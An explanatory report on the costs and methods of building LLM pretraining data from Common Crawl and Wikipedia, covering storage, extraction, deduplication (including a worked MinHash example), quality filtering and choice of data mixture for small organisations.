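# Can small organisations train large language models from Common Crawl and Wikipedia?

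## How do Common Crawl and Wikipedia come into training a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, much of which is free. Common Crawl, a Californian non-profit, gives away an archive of web pages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, gives away complete copies of the encyclopedia. When OpenAI built GPT-3, the 2020 model from which the first ChatGPT was developed, it took most of the training text from Common Crawl and a small part from Wikipedia. Most developers have since used some version of that mix. Free text therefore seems to make training more feasible for organisations without a large technology company's money, though people disagree about how much it helps.

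### Training in outline

Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads, which average about three quarters of an English word. A common word usually becomes one token and a rare word several. The model is a long series of calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next.

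A language model's parameters start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the training program feeds in a stretch of real text, checks the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts each parameter slightly to raise that probability. Engineers track progress through the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over the text. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Pretraining needs no human labels because the text itself contains the right answers, which is why raw web text is useful. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study of Common Crawl for the Mozilla Foundation, notes that the quantities of text are too large to write, label or review by hand.

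Pretraining produces a base model, which can reliably do little besides continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage. Two short stages followed, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering text and one on long documents. In post-training, the model was trained to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and receives a reward for good results. The stages up to the finished base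 model, where Common Crawl and Wikipedia mainly matter, took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

A training run needs text, computing and skilled people. Specialised chips called GPUs do the computing, which engineers measure in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The number of operations rises with both the parameters and the tokens, so a model twice as large, trained on twice as much text, takes roughly four times as much computing. Ettinger and colleagues used a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, which would have cost about $2.75 million to rent at $2 per chip per hour.

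The need for people is easier to overlook. Somebody has to choose and clean the text, test candidate mixtures on small models, restart the run when it crashes and judge the result. *Olmo 3* has more than sixty authors. Cleaning has itself become expensive. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) count collecting, processing and filtering data among the main costs of training a language model.

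### The two corpora

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small firms the kind of web data that only a search company could otherwise collect. He had sold an advertising company to Google four years earlier and then worked there, which left him worried that Google's store of web data would let it monopolise innovation. In an interview that Baack quotes, he called this "data moat" an incredible advantage. Common Crawl remains small, with about 18 staff. It gets most of its money from the Elbaz family's foundation and stores its files free on Amazon's servers under a sponsorship scheme.

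Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* holds more than 300 billion pages, which anyone may download. The organisation adds a self-contained collection, called a snapshot, roughly every month. The latest contains 2.2 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). A program called a crawler visits web addresses and saves what it finds, taking more pages from sites that many other sites link to, either directly or through a few intermediate sites. The archive is therefore a sample of the web, and Common Crawl's staff object when people describe it as the whole web. They deliberately leave most of the cleaning to users, because researchers who study hate speech or spam need pages that a model builder would throw away.

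Common Crawl never copies an entire site, so it contains no complete Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, offers every public wiki in full on its *Wikimedia Downloads* page. These downloads contain the source text that editors type, including formatting codes. A developer has to strip out the codes or get the articles as finished web pages, which the foundation supplies through a separate service with a free account. The English edition has more than seven million articles, and more than 300 language editions are active, as DW reported in January 2026. A Creative Commons licence permits both commercial and non-commercial use. The articles are free, but some companies pay the foundation for frequent updates, heavier access and technical support, according to *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*.

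### How GPT-3 set the recipe

In 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, Google built a cleaned corpus from a single Common Crawl snapshot for a model series called T5. GPT-3 made training on Common Crawl standard, partly because it worked so well and partly because OpenAI published the proportions of each source in the training data.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, started from 41 monthly collections dating from 2016 to 2019, which came to 45 terabytes of compressed text. They had found that raw or lightly filtered Common Crawl tended to be of lower quality than more curated collections. So they kept the pages that most resembled a set of good reference texts, removed near-duplicate documents, and were left with 570 gigabytes. They then added smaller collections that they trusted more: WebText2 (pages that the company found by following links),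 two sets of books, and English Wikipedia. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens in all, in these proportions:

| Source | Times read | Share of training | Tokens available (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 |
| First book collection | 1.9 | 8% | 12 |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 0.44 | 60% | 410 |
| Second book collection | 0.43 | 8% | 55 |

The "times read" column shows that GPT-3's training covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text but went through Wikipedia more than three times. Brown and colleagues accepted a little overfitting, meaning that the model learns particular passages too closely, in exchange for better training text on average. Baack and Common Crawl both say that Common Crawl made up more than 80% of GPT-3's data. This figure is its share of the tokens OpenAI had collected (410 billion out of 499 billion),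 but it made up 60% of the text used in training.

Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models that appeared between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 of them used some filtered version of Common Crawl. The number may be higher, because several developers disclosed too little about their data to tell. BigScience, an international project to build an open alternative to the big companies' models, included filtered Common Crawl partly because leaving it out might have invalidated comparisons with earlier models.

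Wikipedia's share of training data has shrunk since 2020. *SwaFlow* (2026), a paper on an experimental family of models that reuses Olmo 3's pretraining mix, reports that filtered Common Crawl text makes up 76% of that mix and English Wikipedia 0.04%. Wikipedia still contributes a little under three billion tokens, about as many as in 2020, but the amount of web text has grown more than tenfold.

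### The claim and the doubts

The strongest version of the claim is that anyone can enter the field because the main raw material of language models is free. Pretraining uses far more text than any other stage, and most of that text comes from Common Crawl, an archive that anyone can download. The methods are also public, since several groups have published their code and data mixtures along with their models.

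The hope that Common Crawl would help small organisations predates large language models. infoDOCKET's *Web Search What's Common Crawl All About* (2013) cited an estimate by Common Crawl's then director that a programmer could start analysing the archive for about $25, and presented the free pages as a way to try things that otherwise required resources on Google's scale. Common Crawl's *Our Mission* promises "small startups or even individuals" data that only large search companies used to have. Common Crawl's *The Impact* goes further, claiming that democratising data "allows smaller entities to compete with larger organizations."

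"Free" here means free of charge. Langlais and colleagues point out that text anyone can see online is often still under copyright, and that most web pages contain too little information to determine which licence applies. This legal problem is separate from the economic doubts, which would remain even if every page were in the public domain.

Free text removes one cost of training a language model but leaves others, including computing. If text was never the largest cost, removing it changes little, and rich developers also get the text for free. GPT-3 was an early sign of how much computing costs can limit developers. A bug in the filtering left some test questions in its training data, and OpenAI found the mistake but judged a second run too expensive. Training datasets have grown since then. According to Langlais and colleagues, the latest publicly documented models were trained on 14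 to 36 trillion tokens, about 50 to 120 times as many as GPT-3.

Another doubt is that the public text may not be the text that matters most. Nearly two fifths of GPT-3's training text came from neither Common Crawl nor Wikipedia, and OpenAI did not publish those other collections. Post-training also needs a different kind of material. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI paid workers to write example answers and rank the model's attempts from best to worst, and no web crawl contains a ready supply of such data. Many developers now say little about their data, so it is hard for outsiders to know what is missing. Defenders of the claim can reply that public substitutes for the private data exist or will appear. One can test how good these substitutes are.

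The remaining doubt is whether a small organisation that could train a model has any reason to, when better ones are available to download. These models are called "open" in two senses. An open-weight model comes with its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and train it further, but its developer usually keeps the training data secret. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an example. A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, also comes with its training data and code, so others can inspect or repeat the work.

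The difference may not matter much to a firm that only wants a working product, but it can matter a great deal to a scientist. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of a model whose hidden training data happened to include the questions from a later test. Its score would look like ability, and nobody outside could check. Fully open models also weaken the argument for starting with a raw crawl, since they come with text that someone has already cleaned.

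### Who is small, and what would count as success

A small actor here is an organisation that cannot spend more than about $10 million on a training run. That includes both hobbyists and national research institutes, so it helps to split the range. The rental figures below assume that each GPU costs $2 an hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues used, and that the whole budget goes on renting GPUs.

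- Individuals and small laboratories have up to $20,000, enough to rent one machine with eight GPUs for about seven weeks.
- Start-ups and university groups have up to $1 million, or a cluster of 1,024 GPUs for just under three weeks.
- Institutes and consortia have up to $10 million, or the same cluster for more than six months. Many of them pay little of this in cash, because a government or a company gives them time on a supercomputer.

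Common Crawl is free for individuals and institutes alike, but they can do very different things with it. An individual can process only a small fraction of it and has to rely on versions that others have filtered. An institute can afford to build its own corpus and employ people to work on it full time. A conclusion that holds for one size of organisation may well be wrong for another.

Whether training is workable also depends on what the organisation wants, which may be to learn something rather than to produce a strong model. A university group that trains a weak model from scratch may still find out how a change in the data alters the result, which it could not do with a model whose data it has never seen. Ettinger and colleagues support this use by releasing a sample of 150 billion tokens, alongside their full mix of about six trillion, for people with less computing power.

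It can also mean a model that is useful for a particular language or field, such as Danish or contract law. The model doesn't need to be good at everything, but it has to beat whatever its users could otherwise get, including a downloaded model with some extra training on Danish text or contracts. Whether it can depends on whether the public corpora hold enough of the right text, and Common Crawl is heavily weighted towards English.

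The most demanding sense is parity with the leading models, which is what "compete with larger organizations" suggests if taken literally. That standard keeps rising, because the leading organizations can download the same pages and spend far more on everything else.

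## How much text do they hold, and what does it cost to store?

Small organisations can download the same pages as the leading developers without keeping a copy of the whole archive, which few could justify. According to Common Crawl's *About*, the collection exceeds 10 pebibytes, or about 11,000 terabytes. Most of that volume is page code and repeated visits to the same sites, and the text worth training on comes to a few tens of terabytes.

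### What a snapshot contains

Common Crawl collected its November 2026 snapshot between 6 and 19 November. The snapshot contains 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains. Common Crawl reports that about 35% of the pages (767.9 million) came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The snapshot takes up 382 tebibytes (TiB) uncompressed, or about 420 terabytes (TB), the unit in which disks are sold.

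Nobody has to handle that volume, because Common Crawl compresses the files and offers them in three forms:

| File type | What it contains | Compressed size (TiB) | Average per page (kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARC | The page as the server sent it, with a record of the request and reply | 87.78 | 44 |
| WAT | Details about the page, such as its title and links | 14.26 | 7 |
| WET | The plain text | 6.03 | 3 |

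WAT files mainly interest people who study how sites link to one another, so a model builder chooses between WARC and WET. The WET files are only about 7% of the size of the WARC files. Most of the difference is the code that tells a browser how to lay out a page, run its menus and follow its links. Pictures and video account for little of it, since about 90% of a snapshot consists of ordinary HTML web pages, according to *The April 2026 web, by the numbers* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

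Wikipedia's article on Saturn, an example in Common Crawl's *Get Started*, gives a rough idea of how much smaller a page's text is than its HTML. The HTML was 634,511 bytes in November 2024. The WET text, from a crawl a year earlier, was 80,489 bytes, about an eighth as much. Even that text includes menu entries, such as "Donate" and "Recent changes", before the article itself.

### Ready-made text or a fresh extraction

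A developer can use Common Crawl's WET text or extract the text again from the WARC files. The WET download is less than a tenth the size, but Common Crawl's general-purpose extraction keeps nearly all the words on a page, including menus and cookie notices.

AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, tested whether extracting text from WARC files produces a better Arabic model than using WET files. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch three times, on about 25 billion tokens each, and changed only the source of the text. The first version used WET files. The other two used text extracted from WARC files, one with Resiliparse, which is fast but leaves in some clutter, and one with Trafilatura, which tries to keep only the main content. Average accuracy on ten Arabic tests was 33.39% with WET, 33.60% with Resiliparse and 34.03%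 with Trafilatura.

The best method therefore gained about 0.6 percentage points, and some of that may be due to chance. In a companion experiment by the same team, extra filtering lowered accuracy by 0.35 points, though it should have helped.

The two programs differ much more in speed. On 10,000 pages, Trafilatura took 853 seconds and Resiliparse took 25. At those speeds, a single process would need about six years to handle all 2.2 billion pages of a snapshot with Trafilatura and about two months with Resiliparse, so a developer has to spread the work over many processors. AlOtaibi and colleagues chose Trafilatura, which was practical because only about 0.6% of Common Crawl's pages are in Arabic. Ettinger and colleagues, who needed English text from 104 snapshots for Olmo 3, used Resiliparse and reused text that an earlier project had extracted with it.

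For an individual or a small laboratory, WET is the sensible default. Mathematics is one exception, because plain extraction tends to garble formulas. Olmo 3's training data includes a separate set of Common Crawl pages reprocessed to preserve the notation.

### Why petabytes do not mean petabytes of text

Common Crawl looks for addresses it has never visited, but it also returns to popular pages to keep each snapshot current. A popular page can therefore appear in the archive dozens of times.

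Three of Common Crawl's staff have measured how stable the sample is. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, treat crawling as repeated draws from a changing pool of domains. Part of the pool, a share κ, is a permanent core that every crawl visits. The rest comes and goes. In their model, the share of one snapshot's domains that turn up again t crawls later is

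κ + (1 − κ) × c × αᵗ

where c is the fraction of the changing domains that each crawl picks up and α is the fraction that survives from one crawl to the next. Because α is below one, the second term shrinks towards zero as the snapshots get further apart, and the overlap settles at κ. Fitting the model to crawls from 2020 to 2025 gave a κ of about 0.4. This is a result about domains, so it leaves open how many individual pages recur. A news site can belong to the core and still supply new articles every month.

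Common Crawl's snapshots contain many copies of the same text, but the organisation finds almost no overlap when it compares the exact content of pages in different snapshots. The overlap is about as small as the 1% error in its estimation method. This comparison treats a page as new if a single character has changed, and many pages carry a date, an advertisement or a code that differs on every visit. Developers find far more copies once they strip out the page code. Olmo 3's data team compared extracted text across the 104 snapshots it used and found that 67% of the documents left after basic filtering were exact duplicates.

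The full sequence for Olmo 3 shows how much disappears between the raw crawl and the training run:

| Stage | Documents remaining (billions) |
|---|---|
| 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 |
| After filters for language, length, spam and repetition | 38.8 |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 |
| After cutting passages that recur across documents | 9.7 |
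| Used in the final training mix | 3.15 |

The first step discards the most, partly because Ettinger and colleagues kept only English, so a team that wanted every language would keep far more. Near copies include the same article on several sites with different headers and footers. The step that cuts recurring passages removes few whole documents but 14% of the remaining text, much of it menus and standard notices.

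After cleaning, the pool held 36.5 terabytes of uncompressed text, or 8.14 trillion tokens. AlOtaibi and colleagues give the size of the compressed WARC files from 2013 to 2024, which cover roughly the same crawls, as 5.9 petabytes, so the clean English text was about 0.6% of the size of those raw files. The final mix took 4.51 trillion tokens from the pool, with the best pages repeated up to seven times and the worst left out.

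The pool averages about 78 billion tokens for each of its 104 snapshots. A single snapshot cleaned on its own would yield more, because fewer of its pages would be removed as duplicates. A developer who wants trillions of tokens still has to combine many snapshots, but one may be enough to train a small model.

### Wikipedia's size and share

Wikipedia is tiny by comparison. According to Wikipedia, the English edition's 7.15 million articles contained just over five billion words in March 2026, or nearly seven billion tokens at three quarters of a word per token. Training sets usually contain fewer Wikipedia tokens. Olmo 3's pool has 3.69 billion tokens from the standard English and Simple English editions and their sister project Wikibooks. Its text dates from March 2023, and the conversion to plain text probably also lost some material.

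Wikimedia's server listed the compressed file of English Wikipedia articles for September 2025 at 24.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Model builders normally want only the articles. According to Wikipedia, the current text of all pages, including discussions and user pages, takes up about 166 gigabytes, and all past revisions of every page take up about 28 terabytes.

omarkamali's *Wikipedia Monthly* counted 56.3 million articles in 342 languages in January 2026. If they were all as long as the English ones, the compressed download would be about 190 gigabytes. It is probably smaller, because articles in smaller editions tend to be shorter.

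Those who want to avoid the formatting codes can use a cleaned version of Wikipedia such as Hugging Face's *FineWiki*, which covers 325 languages and keeps the tables and mathematics that an older, widely used version left out. For the source text, the Wikimedia Foundation now discourages use of its traditional XML files and directs users to a newer export.

The full list of sources for Olmo 3's main pretraining stage puts Wikipedia's 0.04% share in context:

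| Source | Tokens available (billions) | Tokens in the mix (billions) | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 | 409 | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 2.6% |
| Papers with formulas | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% |

The mathematical pages also come from Common Crawl, so Common Crawl's real share is nearly 79%. The mix repeats the code about three times and the mathematical pages more than four times, but it includes only about two thirds of the Wikipedia text. GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over. Ettinger and colleagues explain that a good but small source may have little effect in a stage of nearly six trillion tokens, and that it is better to save it for later.

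They did save some of it for the short stage that follows, for which they had another model write reading-comprehension questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages. These made up 3% of that stage's 100 billion tokens, which was more text than Wikipedia itself contributed to the main stage. In a trial run of 10 billion tokens, replacing ordinary web text with about four billion tokens of these questions and answers raised scores on a group of question-answering tests by nearly two points. Wikipedia was useful here as a dependable source of facts for making other training material.

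Wikipedia matters more for languages with little presence on the web. Arabic is the sixth most spoken language in the world but accounts for well under 1% of web pages, so a developer working in a smaller language may have to search billions of pages for a modest amount of text. A Wikipedia edition provides text that is already identified by language and edited by volunteers, though in many languages it will be far too small to train a model by itself.

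Some developers have also used Wikipedia to judge the quality of other text. The reference texts for GPT-3's quality filter included Wikipedia articles. The filter for Olmo 3, a later model, was trained on helpful answers and chat conversations instead.

### What storage costs

The table below compares three collections that a small organisation might keep. The third is a cleaned corpus of 15 trillion tokens, near the lower end of what recent documented models have used. At Olmo 3's average of about 4.5 bytes per token, it takes up 67 terabytes uncompressed. The costs are based on round planning figures, not quotations, of $23 per terabyte per month for cloud storage and $30 per terabyte for hard disks.

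| Collection | Size (terabytes) | Cloud, one month | Cloud, one year | Disks, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One snapshot as WET | 6.6 | $150 | $1,800 | $400 |
| One snapshot as WARC | 96.5 | $2,200 | $27,000 | $5,800 |
| Cleaned corpus, 15 trillion tokens | 67 | $1,500 | $19,000 | $4,000 |

The disk column covers two copies, because disks fail, but leaves out electricity and the machine that houses the disks. On these assumptions, disks for two copies cost less than three months of cloud storage for one. Cloud storage can cost more than the table assumes. *Accessibility Barriers in Multi-Terabyte Public Datasets* (Bara, 2025) cites €7,500 a month for 160 terabytes of satellite data, about twice the rate used here.

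An individual with $20,000 could easily afford to store a WET snapshot, but a year of cloud storage for the WARC version would cost more than their entire budget. For an institute, storage is a minor expense. A year of cloud storage for the full 15-trillion-token corpus costs less than 1% of the $2.75 million it would have cost to rent the computing for Olmo 3. If disks cost three times the assumed price, storing two copies of that corpus on them would cost about $12,000.

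According to Bara, temporary files created during processing can take up five to ten times as much space as the source data, which would be 33 to 66 terabytes for one WET snapshot. Developers can avoid most of this by streaming, which means reading one file at a time, keeping the useful text and deleting the rest.

Compression would shrink the cleaned corpus further, but many training programs read the text as a list of token numbers. At four bytes per number, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, which saves little space compared with uncompressed text. Small experiments need much less. The 150-billion-token sample that accompanies Olmo 3 is about 0.7 terabytes of text and fits on an ordinary laptop drive.

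### Moving the data

Cloud companies usually charge customers an egress fee to move data out of their systems. Bara gives Amazon's 2025 rate as $0.09 per gigabyte and concludes that downloading a 34-terabyte crawl costs $2,400 to $3,000. At that rate, the November 2026 WARC files would cost about $8,700 to download.

Common Crawl contradicts this, stating that anyone may download the files over the web free of charge, without an Amazon account. Nagel (2022), one of Common Crawl's engineers, told a worried user the same in *S3 download cost from CommonCrawl?*. Bara therefore appears to have applied an ordinary customer's rate to files that Amazon's sponsorship exempts from it.

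Time is the more serious obstacle to downloading. The user who wrote to Nagel was getting only one megabyte per second. At that speed, a WET snapshot takes about 77 days and the WARC version three years. A steady connection of one gigabit per second would cut these times to about 15 hours for WET and nine days for WARC. Nagel said a month of WARC files calls for "a stack of hard disks" and recommended processing the data where it is already stored.

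The archive is stored in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, us-east-1. A developer who rents processors there can read the WARC files without paying for transfer or storing them, then download only the cleaned text. If one snapshot yields 78 billion tokens of English, that text takes up about 0.35 terabytes, and moving it out of Amazon's cloud costs roughly $30. Working from another Amazon region adds small transfer fees, and Common Crawl warns that certain network settings can also lead to charges.

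Egress fees do apply to a developer's own files. Suppose a university cleans 15 trillion tokens on Amazon's machines and then finds cheaper GPUs with another provider. Moving the uncompressed corpus there would cost about $6,000 at Bara's rate, and the university would pay again to download another copy. In *Run AI workloads on any cloud, store on Hugging Face*, Jha, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose keeping such data with Hugging Face, which charges no egress fees, so that a team can rent GPUs wherever they are cheapest.

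In May 2026 Common Crawl also began placing copies of new snapshots on Hugging Face as an experiment. Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available in a Hugging Face Storage Bucket* (2026) describes a full set of WARC, WAT and WET files, with faster access from parts of Google's cloud in the eastern United States and western Europe and from parts of Amazon's in western Europe. The mirror has no crawls from before 2026, according to Daft's *Common Crawl*, a guide for users of a data-processing program. It has none of the 104 snapshots used for Olmo 3, so anyone who wants the older crawls still has to get them from Amazon.

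Both sites also carry an index that lists each page's address, detected language and position in the WARC files. Hugging Face reports searching the index for all 2.19 billion pages of the April snapshot in a few minutes for a few cents. A team that wants only Arabic can use the index to find and download only those pages. Arabic makes up 0.6% of the November snapshot, so the team would download about 13 million pages, or 0.6 terabytes of WARC data instead of 96.5. The language labels contain some errors, so AlOtaibi and colleagues checked the selected pages with a second program.

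## What does it take to turn a raw crawl into training data?

Developers clean a crawl with a series of programs, each of which removes a different kind of unwanted text. Anyone can download these programs, and running them is fairly cheap. Deciding how strict each one should be is expensive, because developers do this by training models on different versions of the data and comparing the results.

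Much of the evidence comes from four English-language projects. Dolma 3 is the Allen Institute's training data for Olmo 3. Hugging Face described FineWeb in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), and a group of universities and companies produced DCLM (DataComp for Language Models). Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues built a newer pipeline, described in *FLUX* (2026), and compared it with FineWeb and DCLM, which have become the usual points of comparison.

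### Extraction and language

For Arabic, AlOtaibi and colleagues gained less than half a point by extracting text with Trafilatura instead of the faster Resiliparse. Gowtham and colleagues found a larger difference for English. They ran both programs on 10,000 WARC files, a tenth of a snapshot, and trained a 530-million-parameter model on 10.6 billion tokens from each output. The model trained on Trafilatura's text averaged 43.3% on nine multiple-choice tests, and the one trained on Resiliparse's averaged 40.9%. But Trafilatura kept 35% less English text and took 47 hours on a 32-processor machine, compared with under seven for Resiliparse.

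Part of that gain may disappear because the next filters remove much of the same clutter. An earlier pipeline by the same team was ahead of DCLM after extraction but lost most of its lead once both pipelines had applied their filtering rules.

A small classifier then identifies the language of each page. Dolma 3 and FLUX both use one that recognises 176 languages, and keep a page if it gives English a probability of at least 65%. In 10,000 files from March 2025, this step set aside 156 million of 235 million pages. FLUX moves those pages to a separate multilingual collection, so a team working in another language could start from them.

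### Rules for obvious rubbish

Rule-based filters use simple counts to decide which pages to remove. FLUX rejects a page if it has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, if its average word length is outside three to ten characters, or if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates. It also requires common words such as "the" and "of" to make up at least a fifth of the text, which removes pages such as lists of product names while ordinary English prose passes easily.

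Ettinger and colleagues recorded how many pages each rule removed from Dolma 3 and how much of the running time it used:

| Step | Share of all pages removed | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked web addresses | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Too short or too long | 40.4% | 8.0% |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 12.5% | 31.4% |
| Standard phrases such as "items in cart" | 2.8% | 10.0% |
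| Not English | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Badly formed sentences | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Scoring for quality (removes nothing yet) | 0% | 24.6% |

The length and symbol rules removed nearly 63% of the pages in about 12% of the processing time, so running them early saves time. Ettinger and colleagues recommend running the slow language check late. It removed few pages here, probably because most foreign-language pages had already failed rules designed for English. A team working in Thai or Arabic would have to adjust those rules or lose good text.

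Gowtham and colleagues tested how much the rules help. With only the address and language checks, their 10,000 files yielded 42.4 billion tokens after deduplication, and a model trained on a sample of that text averaged 41.8%. Adding standard rules that reject whole pages raised the score to 44.2% but left only 23.4 billion tokens. The final version removes individual lines, such as cookie notices, and no longer rejects a whole page for containing a word on a blocklist. It kept 27.2 billion tokens and raised the score to 45.5%.

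FineWeb's rules scored 44.3% in the same test and DCLM's scored 44.4%. Each figure comes from one training run of a small model, so the differences between the three finished pipelines are less certain than the benefit of using rules.

### Finding near copies

Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can reduce each page to a short number, called a hash, and look for numbers that recur. But changing a single letter changes the hash completely, so this method misses near copies. Comparing every page with every other is impractical. Dolma 3 still had 12.8 billion pages, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, after exact copies were removed.

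MinHash, the standard solution, gives similar pages similar fingerprints. Take two short documents:

- A: "The library opens at nine every day except Sunday"
- B: "The library opens at nine every day except Monday"

The program splits each document into overlapping three-word phrases. Each has seven phrases, and six appear in both. There are eight different phrases in all, so the overlap, known as the Jaccard similarity, is 6/8, or 75%. The program then gives every phrase a random-looking number using several different hash functions. The numbers below are invented:

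| Phrase | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the library opens | both | 52 | 17 | 88 |
| library opens at | both | 31 | 64 | 45 |
| opens at nine | both | 77 | 90 | 23 |
| at nine every | both | 12 | 38 | 71 |
| nine every day | both | 95 | 26 | 60 |
| every day except | both | 44 | 83 | 39 |
| day except Sunday | A | 68 | 9 | 54 |
| day except Monday | B | 29 | 71 | 92 |

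For each hash function, the program keeps only the smallest number in each document. Document A's fingerprint is 12, 9, 23 and document B's is 12, 17, 23, so two of the three numbers match. Each of the eight phrases is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents' numbers match whenever that phrase is one of the six they share. The chance of a match therefore equals the overlap, which is 75%, and with hundreds of hash functions the share of matching numbers comes close to that figure.

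The program still has to find matching fingerprints without comparing all of them. Dolma 3's version calculates 286 numbers per page and groups them into 26 bands of 11. It compares two pages only if they agree on every number in at least one band, which a computer can discover by sorting. For two pages with overlap s, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶

The chance that two pages become candidate duplicates is about 1% if they share half their phrases, 67% at an overlap of 75%, 90% at 80%, and almost 100% at 90%. A further check calculates the candidates' actual overlap. The library notices fall below Dolma 3's target of 80%, so both would probably stay. Changing one word on a 500-word page would leave an overlap of about 99%, and the program would delete the older copy.

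Ettinger and colleagues split their pages into 32 groups and searched each group separately for near copies, which saves memory but misses copies that fall into different groups. FLUX instead uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of every phrase seen so far, and drops a paragraph if more than 80% of its phrases are already on record. On two snapshots from late 2025, this cut 602 billion tokens to 398 billion. Gowtham and colleagues note that a single record for the whole archive would not fit in a machine's memory.

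FineWeb does not remove copies across snapshots, which partly explains why it got 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots while Dolma 3 got 8.14 trillion from 104.

### Models that judge quality

Developers train a classifier on examples of good and bad pages and use it to score the remaining pages, because rules can't distinguish a clear explanation of photosynthesis from fluent but empty marketing text.

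DCLM used a simple classifier that judges text by its words and short phrases. It learned from example answers for chatbots and highly rated posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Filtering with it left 3.8 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value. Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, rated a sample of pages, and a much smaller classifier learned to imitate its ratings. That classifier kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

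The small classifier was necessary because having Llama 3 read all 15 trillion tokens would have taken too much computing. Reading a token takes about a third as much computing per parameter as training on it, so the full job would have taken about twice the computing used in the main training stage of Olmo 3's larger model.

Small classifiers also differ widely in speed. Gowtham and colleagues scored 100 billion tokens in 30 minutes with a simple word-based classifier, while a neural network with 110 million parameters took 21.5 hours. At those speeds, scoring a corpus the size of FineWeb on the same equipment would take about three days with the word-based classifier and more than four months with the neural network.

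Strict filtering seems to be worth the loss of text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compared DCLM's filtered text with the collection it came from, which was ten times larger. For models with up to 12.6 billion parameters, training on the filtered text for up to ten passes worked better than a single pass through the larger collection. The result depended on adjusting a training setting that discourages memorisation.

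FLUX combines DCLM's classifier with one of its own and keeps a page that passes either. A three-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data averaged 51.9% on the nine tests, compared with 50.5% for DCLM and 48.8% for FineWeb. Some of that lead should be discounted, because FLUX's own classifier was trained to favour pages that resemble the practice questions published with those same tests, so higher scores were to be expected.

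### Removing test questions

Web pages sometimes contain test questions, which inflate the scores of models trained on them. The usual remedy is to search the corpus for long sequences of words that also appear in a test.

Filtered web text seems to contain few test questions. Gowtham and colleagues checked 62 million documents against their nine tests and found matches in 243. Specialised collections of mathematics and exercises are more likely to contain test questions. Marin, a fully open model project that began at Stanford University, was late in training its 32-billion-parameter model when it found questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in its data. They were in a copy of a training set that Marin had downloaded from the Allen Institute, and it had to replace its mathematics data for the last part of the run.

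Marin now removes any document that shares a 13-word sequence with a test. This deleted 13.7 billion tokens from its latest corpus, according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026). Some of the deleted documents probably just quoted the same passage as a test question, but the deletions came to only 0.05% of the text.

### Choosing the mix

After cleaning the text, developers decide how much of each kind to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted Dolma 3's web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To choose the proportions of the topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would work best.

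Each trial model had 30 million parameters and was trained on three billion tokens. The team tested the models on a set of tasks and, for each task, fitted an equation that predicts performance from the proportions in the training mixture. A search program then found the mixture with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on how often the same text could be repeated. The chosen mixture contains much more science and software text than the web does. In models with one billion parameters, it improved the average result but lowered results on 13 of 54 tasks.

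*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) examined how small and how few these trials can be. Models with one million parameters ranked mixtures unreliably, but those with 15 million or more ranked them in nearly the same order as models with a billion. The number of trials needed is roughly three times the number of categories.

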